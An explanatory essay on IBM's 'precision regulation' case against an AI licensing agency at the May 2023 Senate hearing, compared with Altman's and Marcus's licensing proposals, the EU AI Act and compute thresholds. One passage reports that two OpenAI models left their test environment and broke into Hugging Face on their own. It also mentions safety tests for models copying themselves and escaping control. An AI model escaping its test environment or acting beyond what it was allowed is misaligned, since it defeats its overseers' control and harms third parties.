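# IBM's case against an AI licensing agency at the May 2023 Senate hearing

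## What Montgomery told the senators

On May 16, 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a US Senate subcommittee heard three witnesses on how the government should regulate artificial intelligence: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, a scientist and emeritus professor at New York University. Altman and Marcus wanted a new public body to license or review powerful AI models. Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, and when a senator asked whether there should be a new agency, she said she did not think so.

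In this debate, a licensing regime would require a company to get government permission before developing or releasing certain AI models. A public body, the licensing agency, would grant or refuse that permission and could later withdraw it. Precision regulation is IBM's name for regulating specific uses of AI, with stricter rules where the risk is greater, instead of regulating the technology itself. IBM favored precision regulation, but Montgomery's answers at the hearing did not clearly reject all licensing.

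### The hearing and the prepared testimony

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. According to the official printed record, the committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal opened by playing a recording of a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He called the hearing the first in a series "intended to write the rules of AI" and said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media. Several of his colleagues said the same, which was unhelpful to Montgomery, who was about to advise against a new regulator. Four committee members from outside the subcommittee also attended: Dick Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Cory Booker and Peter Welch.

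Montgomery ran IBM's privacy program and compliance worldwide and led its AI Ethics Board, which reviews how the company uses and sells AI. She also sat on the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president, and on an AI commission of the US Chamber of Commerce. IBM sells AI mainly to other businesses, and she reminded the senators of this more than once when they asked about consumer products.

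Montgomery set out precision regulation in her prepared statement, *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023), and asked for measures such as impact assessments, in which a company documents how a system performs and whom it could harm. She did not mention a licensing agency or a license for models. The word "license" occurs once, in "society grants our license to operate," meaning that a company depends on public trust.

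One passage in Montgomery's written testimony bears on licensing by implication. She wrote that some people had reacted to generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) by proposing to regulate AI "in a vacuum, rather than its application," and that this would be "a serious error." Requiring a license for a model regardless of its use seems to be an example of that error, but she did not draw that conclusion herself. She also left the passage out of the shorter version she read aloud, which contained nothing for or against an agency.

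### The answers under questioning

The subject of an agency first came up during Durbin's turn. He said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation, and asked Montgomery what had changed. She answered that trust was IBM's reason and that government should regulate AI "at the point of risk," where "technology meets society." These quotations come from *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush version of the hearing published the same day, which carries a warning to check quotations against the video. Durbin then asked Marcus which existing agency could handle the challenge. Marcus said the country probably needed a new cabinet-level organization, and Montgomery did not join in the exchange.

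Graham, the senior Republican on the full committee, made Montgomery take a position. He began with the example of nuclear reactors, which nobody can build without a license from a commission. Altman agreed that AI tools should need a license and said OpenAI would be "enthusiastic" about an agency. Marcus said "Absolutely." Montgomery said she "would have some nuances" and wanted to build on what was already in place. Graham objected that there was no agency that worked. She granted that there was none "that regulates the technology," and he asked whether there should be one. "I don't think so," she said, and started to explain. Graham interrupted, "So, IBM says we don't need an agency. Interesting."

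Graham then asked whether a company should need a license to produce one of these tools. Montgomery tried to return to her general approach, and he told her it was a simple question. She replied, "some of them, potentially, yes," and began to say that risks needed to be clearly defined. Graham had already moved on to Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. A moment later he said he could not understand how she could think such a transformative technology needed no agency. She got as far as "I think we have existing" before he interrupted again.

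Montgomery's answer on an agency was clearer than her answer on licenses. She rejected an agency, though the words just before her refusal limit it to an agency that would regulate the technology, which precision regulation rules out by definition. On licenses, she may have meant that tools built for high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets credit, could need one. Her unfinished remark about defining risks suggests this reading, and it would fit IBM's position. But Graham had asked about a license to *produce* a tool, which is closer to what Altman was proposing, and she accepted the question as he put it. She never said which tools she meant, and no senator asked.

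Chris Coons of Delaware then asked whether the European Union's AI Act, still a draft that sorted AI products by level of risk, was the right model. Montgomery said that it was very consistent with precision regulation, then returned to the proposed agency without being asked. This time she objected to the delay it could cause: "we don't want to slow down regulation to address real risks right now." She said existing regulators had been clear that they could act in their own fields.

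Montgomery's argument is about order and timing, so someone could accept it in full and still want an agency in five years. She added that many of the issues span several fields, including elections, but Coons interrupted before she could say what followed from that. The point could equally support creating a new body, since Marcus had just given the need to coordinate many agencies as one of his reasons for one.

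Coons replied that the existing regulators were short of resources and lacked many of the legal powers they needed. Montgomery agreed while he was still talking, saying "absolutely" and "correct," according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record. This was a considerable concession, because she wanted to rely on those regulators. Hendrix's rush transcript puts both words inside Coons's own speech, where they make little sense, so its readers would miss her agreement.

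Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make as king or queen for a day. Altman's first was an agency that licenses the most capable models, and Marcus included a monitoring agency that could recall products. Montgomery named transparency, a definition of the highest-risk uses, impact assessments and protection of training data. When Kennedy asked her "Governance by whom?", she answered "technology governance, organizational governance, rules" and named no institution. This exchange is probably the hearing's best guide to what IBM wanted, because nobody was pressing her for a yes or a no.

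Booker steered Montgomery toward endorsing an agency. He disclosed that both his parents had worked for IBM, recalled that she had "sort of called not for an agency," and suggested regulating with existing powers now while also building something specialized. He compared this to the regulation of cars, which several federal agencies oversee. When he asked whether she could imagine the need for a nimble agency that did monitoring and other things, she replied, "Oh, absolutely. Yes." He then asked whether she would encourage Congress to work out "the right tailored agency." She answered that Congress should make sure it understood the technology, had the skills and resources to regulate its uses, and could follow emerging risks, and she finished with "So, yes."

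Montgomery's answers to Graham and Booker, given within an hour of each other, appear to conflict but can be reconciled. She told Graham there should be no agency to regulate the technology, and she told Booker that someone should have the means to regulate its *uses*. Her final "yes" to Booker could mean that she supported providing skills and resources but left open whether they should sit in a new body. Booker's wording weakens that reading, because he asked explicitly about an agency and his examples included the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which set standards for the car itself. If Montgomery still opposed an agency, she could have said so then. She did not extend her yes to licenses, which Booker had not mentioned.

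Welch, who spoke after Booker, had concluded that Congress "absolutely" had to have an agency. In Hendrix's text, Welch counted two of the three witnesses as agreeing with him, evidently leaving out Montgomery despite what she had just told Booker. He asked all three about the dangers of creating an agency. Altman worried about slowing American industry and burdening small companies. Marcus named regulatory capture, in which companies control the agency meant to regulate them.

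Montgomery cited "the risk of not holding companies accountable for the harms that they're causing today," with election misinformation as her example. An agency would create this risk only if the work of setting it up distracted from enforcing present law. She had made this point to Coons and seems to have been making it again. When Welch returned to the comparison with reactor licenses, Altman called it a great analogy, Marcus asked for review both before and after release, and Montgomery did not answer.

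### How others summarized her position

The simplified account of IBM's position, that it opposed both an agency and a license, began at the hearing itself. Graham supplied half of it. Mazie Hirono of Hawaii then referred to "two of you" who wanted a licensing scheme, and Welch likewise counted two witnesses in favor of an agency. The senators were right about which witnesses were more enthusiastic, but the simplified account omits Montgomery's "potentially, yes" on licenses and everything she said to Booker.

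Accounts written around the time of the hearing differed in how they covered Montgomery's disagreement over an agency. The Washington Examiner's *IBM executive to ask Congress for ‘precision regulation’ of artificial intelligence* was a preview based on a copy of her remarks. It focused on precision regulation because the prepared text did not mention a dispute over an agency. The law firm Akin Gump (2023), in a memorandum dated the day of the hearing, wrote that witnesses "advocated for a regulatory regime consisting of licensing and transparency requirements." Altman and Marcus advocated both, but Montgomery advocated only transparency requirements, and the sentence omits her disagreement. Gibson Dunn's *“Oversight of AI” and “Artificial Intelligence in Government” Hearings*, a summary by another law firm, was more careful, reporting that senators and witnesses generally agreed that AI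 should have rules but differed over what kind and how far they should go.

A third firm, Pillsbury, listed Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker as senators who had supported a federal AI agency at the hearing. The list may not be complete, but all four were visitors from the full committee. Blumenthal, who would have had to carry a bill through the subcommittee, was less enthusiastic. In Hendrix's version, he said near the end that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles" around them if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise. He also credited Montgomery with raising the hard problem of fitting rules to risks. She was therefore less isolated than Graham's questioning made her look, although Blumenthal allowed in closing that the slowness of Congress might be a reason for a new agency.

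One reason to discount Montgomery's two concessions is that she later declined in writing an idea she had appeared to accept at the hearing. Late in the hearing, Hawley proposed a private right of action, which would let individuals sue AI companies themselves. Blumenthal remarked that the duty of care Montgomery had spoken of earlier fitted that idea, and in the transcript by Hendrix she replied, "No, that's exactly right." She may have been agreeing only about the duty of care. But three weeks later, in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (2023), her written answers to the senators' follow-up questions, she asked for enforcement by regulators "rather than through a private right of action." IBM had time to choose its words in those answers.

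In the same written answers, dated June 5, Montgomery listed seven items in response to Durbin's question about which rules she supported. She proposed that "relevant regulatory agencies with technical expertise" handle enforcement, and that the government set up ways to find gaps where AI could harm consumers and no existing authority could remedy the harm. The second proposal at least partly addresses Coons's complaint about missing powers. The list does not include the specialized agency she had told Booker she could imagine, or a license for any tool.

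## IBM's case for regulating uses through existing agencies

### The origin of precision regulation

IBM had been recommending precision regulation for more than three years when Montgomery testified. Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc, who ran the company's policy unit from Washington and Brussels, set out the approach for AI in *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, published on January 21, 2020. Montgomery and Hagemann had applied the phrase to facial recognition a little earlier, in IBM's *“Precision Regulation” and Facial Recognition*. They wrote there that IBM had also called for this approach to harmful online content.

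Facial recognition is a good example of the case for regulating uses rather than the technology itself. Software that unlocks a phone compares a face with one stored profile, while police software may search for a face among many. The two share much the same components but pose different dangers to civil liberties, and a ban on the technology would cover both. Montgomery and Hagemann wanted the law to forbid mass surveillance and racial profiling, require consent in many commercial settings, and make police forces report how they use the software. They also asked the government to apply export controls to systems that search databases of faces. Export controls work largely through licenses, so IBM did not oppose every form of government permission.

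The 2020 paper turned this into a general scheme. A company would first judge how much harm an AI system could do, based on its intended use, its level of automation and how heavily people would rely on it. A low-risk system would need only a quick appraisal, but for a high-risk use the company would have to document its assessment in detail, keep it for a minimum period and make it open to audit. Duties would also depend on a company's role. Hagemann and Leclerc distinguished "providers," who contribute research and tools, from "owners," who train or run a model in commercial use, because they thought responsibility should fall on whoever can best prevent a given harm.

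Much of the scheme relied on incentives. Companies would test for bias by following agreed standards, without "new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements." Governments could offer a liability safe harbor, or some protection from lawsuits, to companies that certified their compliance. By May 2023 IBM was asking Congress for firmer rules.

### The four parts of the testimony

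Montgomery based her written testimony on a comparison between AI and a wrench, a tool that can help assemble a desk or an airplane. Desks and airplanes are subject to different rules, which depend mainly on how people use the product and hardly at all on the wrench.

She asked for four things. Rules should be stricter for a system that supports decisions on credit, housing or employment than for a chatbot that recommends restaurants. The government should give clear guidance on which uses are high-risk, based partly on the severity and likelihood of harm, so that companies know in advance which requirements apply to the tools they build. People should be told when they are dealing with an AI system and whether they can turn to a human instead. For higher-risk uses, the law should require companies to conduct impact assessments and attest that they have done so, and whoever deploys a high-risk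 system, such as one for law enforcement, should have to keep monitoring and retesting it.

Nearly all of IBM's proposal depends on how high-risk uses are defined, but Montgomery gave examples and no list. The National AI Advisory Committee, of which she was a member, had the same difficulty. NAIAC (2023) borrowed an example from IBM, contrasting a system that recommends television shows with one that screens job applications. Those two are easy to classify because both are extreme cases, and the committee noted "much discussion and disagreement" about which uses are high-risk.

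One of her proposals does not fit the wrench comparison. She wanted the law to make AI developers disclose technical information about how they built a model, how it performs and what data they trained it on. She did not confine this to high-risk uses, so the duty would apparently fall on the maker of a general-purpose model whatever its customers did with it. Since IBM supported this rule, its objection was probably to restricting a model before anyone had settled on a use for it, not to all rules about models.

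That also best explains why she called it a "serious error" to regulate generative AI apart from its applications. She argued that such rules would hinder innovation "arbitrarily," since a restriction on the model blocks its harmless uses along with the dangerous ones. She also argued that rules tied to uses would last longer, because they apply to any system, including those nobody has foreseen. A bank that discriminates against borrowers breaks the same law whether it relies on an old scoring formula or a chatbot. A World Economic Forum (2023) article published the same month also favored precision regulation and warned that regulating the technology itself would turn into "whack-a-mole." The argument for regulating uses is good wherever a harm arises in a use that lawmakers can name.

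Before the hearing, IBM had considered whether general-purpose models weaken the argument. Montgomery and two colleagues, Francesca Rossi and Joshua New, published a guide to such models on May 1, 2023. In IBM's summary of the guide, *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*, they accepted that the models can pose new risks and make old ones worse, such as by producing false but plausible statements. They advised policymakers to promote transparency, keep rules flexible, treat different business models differently and "carefully study emerging risks" while the models stayed on the market. The rules would still be aimed at the companies that deploy AI.

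IBM has been more cautious with its own products than the wrench comparison suggests. Montgomery told the senators that the company's ethics board had been central to its decision to withdraw its general-purpose facial recognition products, in part because of "the risk posed by the technology." IBM gave up those products for good and bad uses alike, although it had argued against blanket bans. The decision shows that IBM could find a general-purpose tool too risky to sell without assessing each use. This doesn't contradict its position on regulation, since a company can hold itself to a stricter standard than it wants in law.

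### "Every agency an AI agency"

Graham cut Montgomery's explanation short at the hearing. A week later, she published it in an op-ed in The Hill, *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*.

Her main reason was expertise. A new AI agency would lack the Federal Railroad Administration's knowledge of railroads, so it would have no clear idea how to regulate AI on them. Self-driving cars should likewise stay with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which already regulates cars. On this view, the hard part of judging an AI system is knowing what can go wrong where people use it. The dangers of an AI braking system come from how trains operate, and a railroad inspector can learn something about AI more easily than an AI specialist can learn the whole railroad business.

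Montgomery also argued that a new agency would take years to create, face the same tight budgets as existing regulators, and complicate powers that already overlap. The point about delay is the strongest, because existing agencies can apply their present powers at once. The point about budgets supports neither side, since Congress would have to fund AI expertise either way. She added that America has "a checkered history" of creating regulators but gave no examples, so that claim is weak.

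Her alternative was to make "every agency an AI agency." Congress would direct agencies to apply their existing authority to AI in their own fields and would fund them to hire experts and work with businesses and universities. A new AI Center of Competence, housed in the General Services Administration or the White House science office, would advise the agencies and keep them up to date but would not regulate. She may have had this center in mind when she told Booker that she could imagine a nimble new body. If so, her answers to him and to Graham are consistent.

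The last part of the plan was a new law, either on privacy or on AI alone, that would give consumers rights over their personal data. It would also require companies to disclose when they use AI to influence consequential decisions about people, along with basic information about how the model works, how they trained it and how it performs in tests for bias. This substantial demand supports her remark that "precision regulation does not mean no regulation."

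The op-ed is most convincing against a single regulator that would take over AI in every industry. Altman proposed a narrower agency that would license only the most capable models. It could leave trains to the railroad regulator and would need expertise in testing models instead. Montgomery did not discuss that kind of agency, and the op-ed does not mention licensing. Her points about delay and cost would apply to it, but her point about railroads mostly would not.

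### Preemption and the right to sue

In her written answers of June 5, 2023, Montgomery gave more detail on how IBM wanted the law to work. Besides declining a private right of action, she asked that it preempt state laws "addressing similar concerns." She gave no argument for preemption. The usual argument is that a company selling across the country would otherwise have to follow different sets of rules.

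Her position on lawsuits is less clear, because at the hearing she had seemed to agree with Blumenthal when he connected a duty of care with Hawley's proposal to let individuals sue. Her written answers suggest a way to reconcile the two statements. She wrote that AI mostly did not need a new liability framework because the common law, the rules courts have developed case by case, could handle most questions. The common law already lets an injured person sue a company for carelessness. IBM could therefore accept a duty of care that courts enforce in the ordinary way and still oppose a new right to sue over each breach of an AI statute. She may have had this distinction in mind, but she did not explain it to Blumenthal.

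She was firmer on Section 230. IBM did not want AI companies to have the protection the law gives online platforms, and it supported broader changes to the law.

Preemption could undo some of this. Most common law on injuries is state law, and Montgomery did not say whether preemption should cover it or only state statutes. If it covered common law, people harmed by an AI system would lose some of the lawsuits she was relying on. Either way, they could not sue under the new federal law and would have to wait for a federal agency to enforce it. Montgomery had agreed with Coons that those agencies were short of resources and legal powers. IBM's plan would protect people only if Congress fixed that. The op-ed asked Congress for resources but did not name a sum.

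### Krishna's argument against licensing

IBM made its explicit case against licensing four months after the hearing, when its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote, "We should not create a licensing regime for AI." His short piece asked Congress to regulate high-risk uses and make companies accountable. *Artificial intelligence news*, IBM's list of its announcements, dates the piece to September 13, 2023. That day, Krishna joined other technology executives at a closed Senate forum, where he opposed the licensing approach that other companies favored, according to an attendee who spoke to Fortune (2023).

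Krishna argued that licensing would hurt open innovation and risk regulatory capture. He said it would raise costs, put small companies and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and "cement the market power of a few players." He did not explain how, but the reasoning is easy to fill in. Applicants would have to pay for testing, paperwork and lawyers. Much of that cost is the same for large and small companies, but a large company can spread it over far more sales. Open-weight models would also be hard to license, because anyone can download and modify them. It is unclear who would need the license for a modified copy, and an agency that withdrew a license could not recall the copies already in circulation. As smaller developers dropped out, the agency would depend more on the remaining companies for technical knowledge, and those companies would gain influence over the standards that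 kept others out.

Montgomery made the political version of this point in an interview that month. She said in the Tyler Morning Telegraph's *IBM exec explains the difference between it and prominent AI competitors* that the rules should not come from "just a handful of the largest technology companies." Marcus had raised the same worry at the hearing.

IBM's positions against licenses and against an agency need separate defenses, because someone can accept Krishna's argument for the first without accepting Montgomery's for the second. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) called licensing impractical and anti-competitive, much as Krishna did, but concluded that the country needed a dedicated AI regulator to write and enforce standards.

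Krishna also compared AI with semiconductors, saying that "we have never licensed the invention of new chips" and that the government regulates when, where and how people use them. The comparison is a stronger argument against licensing the development of models than against licensing their release. Chips are also an awkward example because US export rules have required a license to send certain advanced chips to China since October 2022. The rules define those chips largely by technical performance, so they resemble a threshold for models more than they resemble precision regulation.

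Instead of licensing, Krishna wanted companies that create or deploy AI to be liable for the harm they cause, each according to its role. An employer that uses AI in hiring could not claim immunity from discrimination charges, and a developer whose financial algorithm promoted fraud could be liable for the damage. He called Section 230 a "cautionary tale." In a POLITICO interview the month after the hearing, *IBM CEO: Washington should hold tech firms accountable for AI*, he said that people take more care when they are "legally liable" for what they create, but he did not elaborate on how lawmakers should enforce this.

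Krishna could have pressed harder on one advantage of liability over licensing. A license invites its holder to argue in court that the government approved the product. An article published that November by techUK (2023), a British trade association, came close to making this point when it warned governments not to "grant broad exemptions from liability through licensing regimes." IBM had itself proposed safe harbors in 2020, so its record on exemptions is mixed. The two positions are compatible if a company must meet a standard to be protected, since Krishna objected only to a broad shield that applied "irrespective of reasonable care."

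### IBM's commercial interests

IBM's policy closely matches its interests, although Montgomery wrote in the op-ed that her reasons did not rest on "corporate self-interest." IBM sells AI to more than 4,000 businesses and governments, according to Montgomery (2023) in *Why AI?*, and has few consumer products. Rules aimed at those who deploy AI would fall largely on IBM's customers, such as banks and employers, who would then need help to comply.

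IBM sells that help through watsonx.governance, a product it announced in November 2023 for managing AI to meet "upcoming safety and transparency regulations" (IBM, 2023). IBM called the product a "nutrition label" for AI, nearly the same image Montgomery had used in her testimony for the fact sheets that IBM gives clients about its own models. The product also covers models from other companies and from open-source communities, so IBM could profit from impact assessments even when a customer used a rival's model. Lindsey Sample, an IBM employee, posted the testimony on an IBM forum and wrote that its points on transparency, bias and risk "can be managed and addressed with watsonx.governance."

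This gives IBM a motive for wanting impact assessments and disclosure, but it does not show that the motive produced the policy. IBM published the policy more than three years before it announced the product, although it was already selling AI under the Watson name. Its motive for opposing licenses is less clear. A license required only for the most capable models would probably have burdened OpenAI and Google before IBM, and a company of IBM's size could have afforded one. But IBM's platform lets clients work with open-source models, and a licensing regime that made those models scarce would have hurt its business.

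Readers don't have to trust IBM to judge whether the railroad regulator understands trains better than a new AI agency would. IBM's interests matter more where Montgomery and Krishna gave no evidence, as when they claimed that regulating models would damage innovation.

IBM's position on liability is the best evidence that it would accept some risk to itself, though less than some of its rivals would face. Krishna told POLITICO that his position probably did not make him popular with everybody. He acknowledged that IBM would face legal risk, but said the risk was limited because IBM mainly builds models for other companies, which have a financial interest in obeying the law, whereas all sorts of people use ChatGPT.

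IBM also began competing on liability in September 2023, when it promised to protect business customers from certain copyright and other intellectual property claims over its generative AI. Krishna expected the promise to "accelerate the market." A small company or a volunteer project can rarely offer to cover its users' legal bills, so strict liability for creators could push customers toward large suppliers, the same harm Krishna attributed to licensing. He did not say how small and open-source developers would bear that liability.

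## The case for a licensing agency and the main points of dispute

### What Altman and Marcus proposed

Altman and Marcus agreed that a new public body was needed, but they had different AI systems in mind. Altman wanted licenses for future systems far more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Marcus wanted a review of any system about to reach a huge number of people, which would have covered popular chatbots of the day.

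When Kennedy asked for reforms, Altman proposed three, according to Hendrix's transcript. A new agency would license models above a capability threshold and could revoke their licenses. Models would have to pass specific safety tests, such as whether they can copy themselves and escape their developer's control. Outside experts would audit the results, so neither the company nor the agency would be the sole judge of them. Altman's prepared statement, published in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), had asked for less, suggesting "licensing or registration requirements." A company that only has to register can proceed without waiting for approval.

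Altman also told Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today." He meant it for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. This considerably narrows his disagreement with Montgomery, since he left the AI of 2023 to other rules. He could also have answered her point about delay by arguing that if an agency takes years to build, Congress has to start well before the models that need licensing arrive.

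Marcus took the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as his model. A developer would have to make a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system's benefits outweigh its harms, and qualified outside scientists would check it. He would let companies try a system on one million or ten million people first, but not on a hundred million. After release, an agency would monitor the product and could recall it. As an example, he cited Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which had advised a journalist to get a divorce. Marcus said he would have withdrawn it temporarily, but Microsoft did not.

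The comparison with drugs supports licensing less than it seems. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, based on evidence from patients who have them. A general-purpose model has no such list of uses, so a reviewer could not weigh its benefits against its harms in the same way. Drug approval resembles precision regulation in that it judges specific uses, though it also requires a license.

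Graham's comparison with nuclear plants fits Altman's proposal better. Graham argued that nuclear power could help with climate change but could also be catastrophic, and that licensing lets a country have the benefit while guarding against the danger. He also thought that a company that could lose its license would have a strong reason to be careful. The comparison works for rare, expensive projects by a few known companies, as training a frontier model was in 2023. It is weaker after a model's release, because people can copy a model, while a reactor stays where its owner built it. The science of testing models is also young, whereas engineers know a good deal about how reactors fail.

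Welch cited the commissions that Congress had created when railroads were harming farmers and when Wall Street had no rules. He said Congress needed a body that could keep up with technology because it could not do so itself. This is a good argument for an agency, but an agency can write and enforce rules without issuing licenses.

The best-known scholarly case for regulating the models themselves appeared two months after the hearing. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that it is hard to stop a model's abilities from spreading. If they are right, a regulator's best chance to act comes before a harmful use occurs. They called for safety standards, registration and reporting, and some means of enforcement, with licensing as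 one option.

### One model under both regimes

Suppose a company has trained a new general-purpose model above the threshold. Under a licensing regime, it would run the required tests, open the model to auditors and apply to the agency, which could refuse a license. Under precision regulation as Montgomery described it, the company would disclose information about the training data and the model's performance, then release the model without needing approval. If the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, only the licensing regime would let a regulator block its release. The tests might miss the danger, though. Marcus warned that a test reveals little if the answers were in the model's training data, so the agency would need much the same disclosure of training data that Montgomery wanted.

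Harm can also occur before a model is released. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had gone beyond their test environment and, acting on their own, broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese outlet Yicai. Rules on credit or hiring would not have applied, and a license needed only for release might have come too late. Altman's statement covered "development and release," and the incident is a good reason to include development.

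Next, a bank uses the model to judge loan applicants. Precision regulation is clearly better here. Credit is a high-risk use, so the bank would have to tell applicants about the system, assess it for bias and keep monitoring the results. Existing discrimination law would still apply. The license would help these applicants very little. An agency that tested the model for self-copying and weapons knowledge would not know whether this bank, with its own data and cutoffs, was rejecting qualified people because of their race.

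Finally, a criminal could use the same model to write letters that trick people into sending money. Fraud is already illegal, and a criminal would ignore rules that require filing an impact assessment or telling people that they are dealing with AI. A licensing agency could do somewhat more by requiring the developer to make the model refuse such requests and to watch for suspicious accounts, or lose its license. OpenAI already did some of this voluntarily, according to Altman's statement. But weaker models that need no license can also write persuasive letters, so the criminal could switch to one of those.

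A government could adopt both regimes, and it would need something like Montgomery's for the bank in any case. The main disagreement is whether the dangers that arise before anyone has chosen a use for an AI system justify the burden of licensing.

### Open-ended uses and the EU AI Act

Hirono raised the main objection to precision regulation at the hearing. She said a person can ask the same AI tool for a joke and for help with something like election fraud, and she did not see how Montgomery's approach would distinguish the two uses. Her time ran out before Montgomery could answer.

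Montgomery could have replied that the law does not need to sort requests in advance, because it can punish election fraud whatever tool the offender used. That is a reasonable answer for harms that courts can deal with afterwards, but not for harms that are too large to repair or that lawmakers have not thought of. Altman conceded in his statement that OpenAI "can't anticipate every beneficial use, potential abuse, or failure" of its technology. This counts against a list of high-risk uses, and also against licensing, because testers can only look for dangers that somebody has imagined.

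The EU AI Act, which Montgomery had praised, is the best evidence on this dispute. The original 2021 draft mainly regulated uses of AI. Five days before the hearing, committees of the European Parliament voted to add duties for makers of general-purpose models, and the final 2024 law included such duties, with stricter ones for the most powerful models. European lawmakers had started from roughly IBM's position and decided it was not enough.

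The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order changes. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. By November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

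The EU has postponed the part of the AI Act that Montgomery praised. Its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028.

The EU AI Act is still not a licensing regime. A company can release a general-purpose model in Europe without approval, and the Commission has to act if it wants to stop it, whereas a license would make the company wait. The difference matters most when the regulator is unsure about a model, because the model stays on the market under the Act but would be kept off it under licensing. Much of what Altman wanted can be imposed as ordinary duties. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, mentions risk assessments, including tests for dangerous capabilities, and safety and security measures. Europe's experience therefore supports rules on models, but it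 does not show that a government needs to license them.

### The threshold problem

A licensing regime has to define which models need a license. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked Altman for a definition, and Altman offered two methods. The easier one was to set a threshold for the computing power used in training, though he said the threshold would have to change as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he named the ability to help create new biological agents and the ability to influence a person's behavior or beliefs.

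The biological example is fairly clear, but the one about influence is not. Altman had told Hawley earlier that these models' ability to persuade and manipulate was among his greatest concerns, with an election a year away. If the ability to influence beliefs is enough to require a license, some 2023 models arguably needed one already, contrary to what he told Hirono. He acknowledged that he was improvising, but a law would need a far more exact definition and a test for whether a model meets it.

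Computing power is easier to measure, but Altman's warning about it has proved correct. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it backed California's frontier AI law. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a rule based only on that figure would miss capable models and that such a threshold had not covered the Hugging Face incident, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

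Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, noted that "most" in the disclosure leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have exceeded 10²⁶. The threshold might still cover the very top of the market, as Altman wanted, but it would miss models just below the top that are more capable than anything the senators were discussing in 2023.

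Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers, the same figure at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. That would help for a while, but a fixed threshold can become too high for safety and too low for startups at the same time. If developers needed a third as much computing each year to reach the same ability, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 10²⁵ two years later. Computing also gets cheaper, so more companies cross any fixed threshold over time. The investor David Sacks made this complaint about a draft bill with a 10²⁵ threshold, warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley," according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

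OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies voluntarily limit themselves using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan responded that this measure does not depend on the second stage, which teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. A developer could presumably stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable.

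The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective, partly because the cost of building a capable model keeps falling and more people can build one without permission. The figures from Anthropic strengthen their argument. The best answer is an agency that can change the threshold often and use capability tests as well as computing power. In his statement, Altman asked for standards that experts would regularly update, but he did not explain how an agency would find developers who stayed under the threshold and never reported to it.

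### Protection for incumbents

Hawley told the witnesses that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate." Marcus feared rules that look strict but change little and shut out small companies, and Krishna later shared that worry. Welch's own example, the old railroad commission, gives these concerns some support, since scholars have long cited it as a regulator that came to protect the railroads.

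Altman's answer was to exempt small developers. He wanted the regulatory pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, while startups, researchers and open-source projects worked under lighter rules. This would spare companies that stay small, but a startup trying to catch up would still face the full cost of licensing when it reached the threshold, just as it became a serious competitor. An exemption also would not keep the agency independent of the companies it licenses.

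Altman saw an advantage in having few companies at the frontier, because the government would have fewer to watch. Narayanan and Kapoor saw this as a disadvantage, because a flaw in one dominant model would affect everyone who relied on it. Regulatory capture could also begin with good intentions, as in an exchange where Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules. Altman said he loved his current job and, from the transcript, seems to have offered to recommend other people.

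The evidence about motives is mixed. Anderljung and colleagues included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, all of which might have gained from a license that kept rivals out. But McCandlish said that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. A company that wanted only to burden its rivals would be unlikely to choose a threshold that covers more of its own models, although it would also cover smaller competitors.

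### Agencies and courts

Marcus wanted a new agency to improve coordination and to follow the risks of AI full time. He did not mention that it could also reduce repeated testing. If banks, hospitals and railroads all use the same model, a single agency could test it once, while separate regulators would each have to repeat the work or trust the developer.

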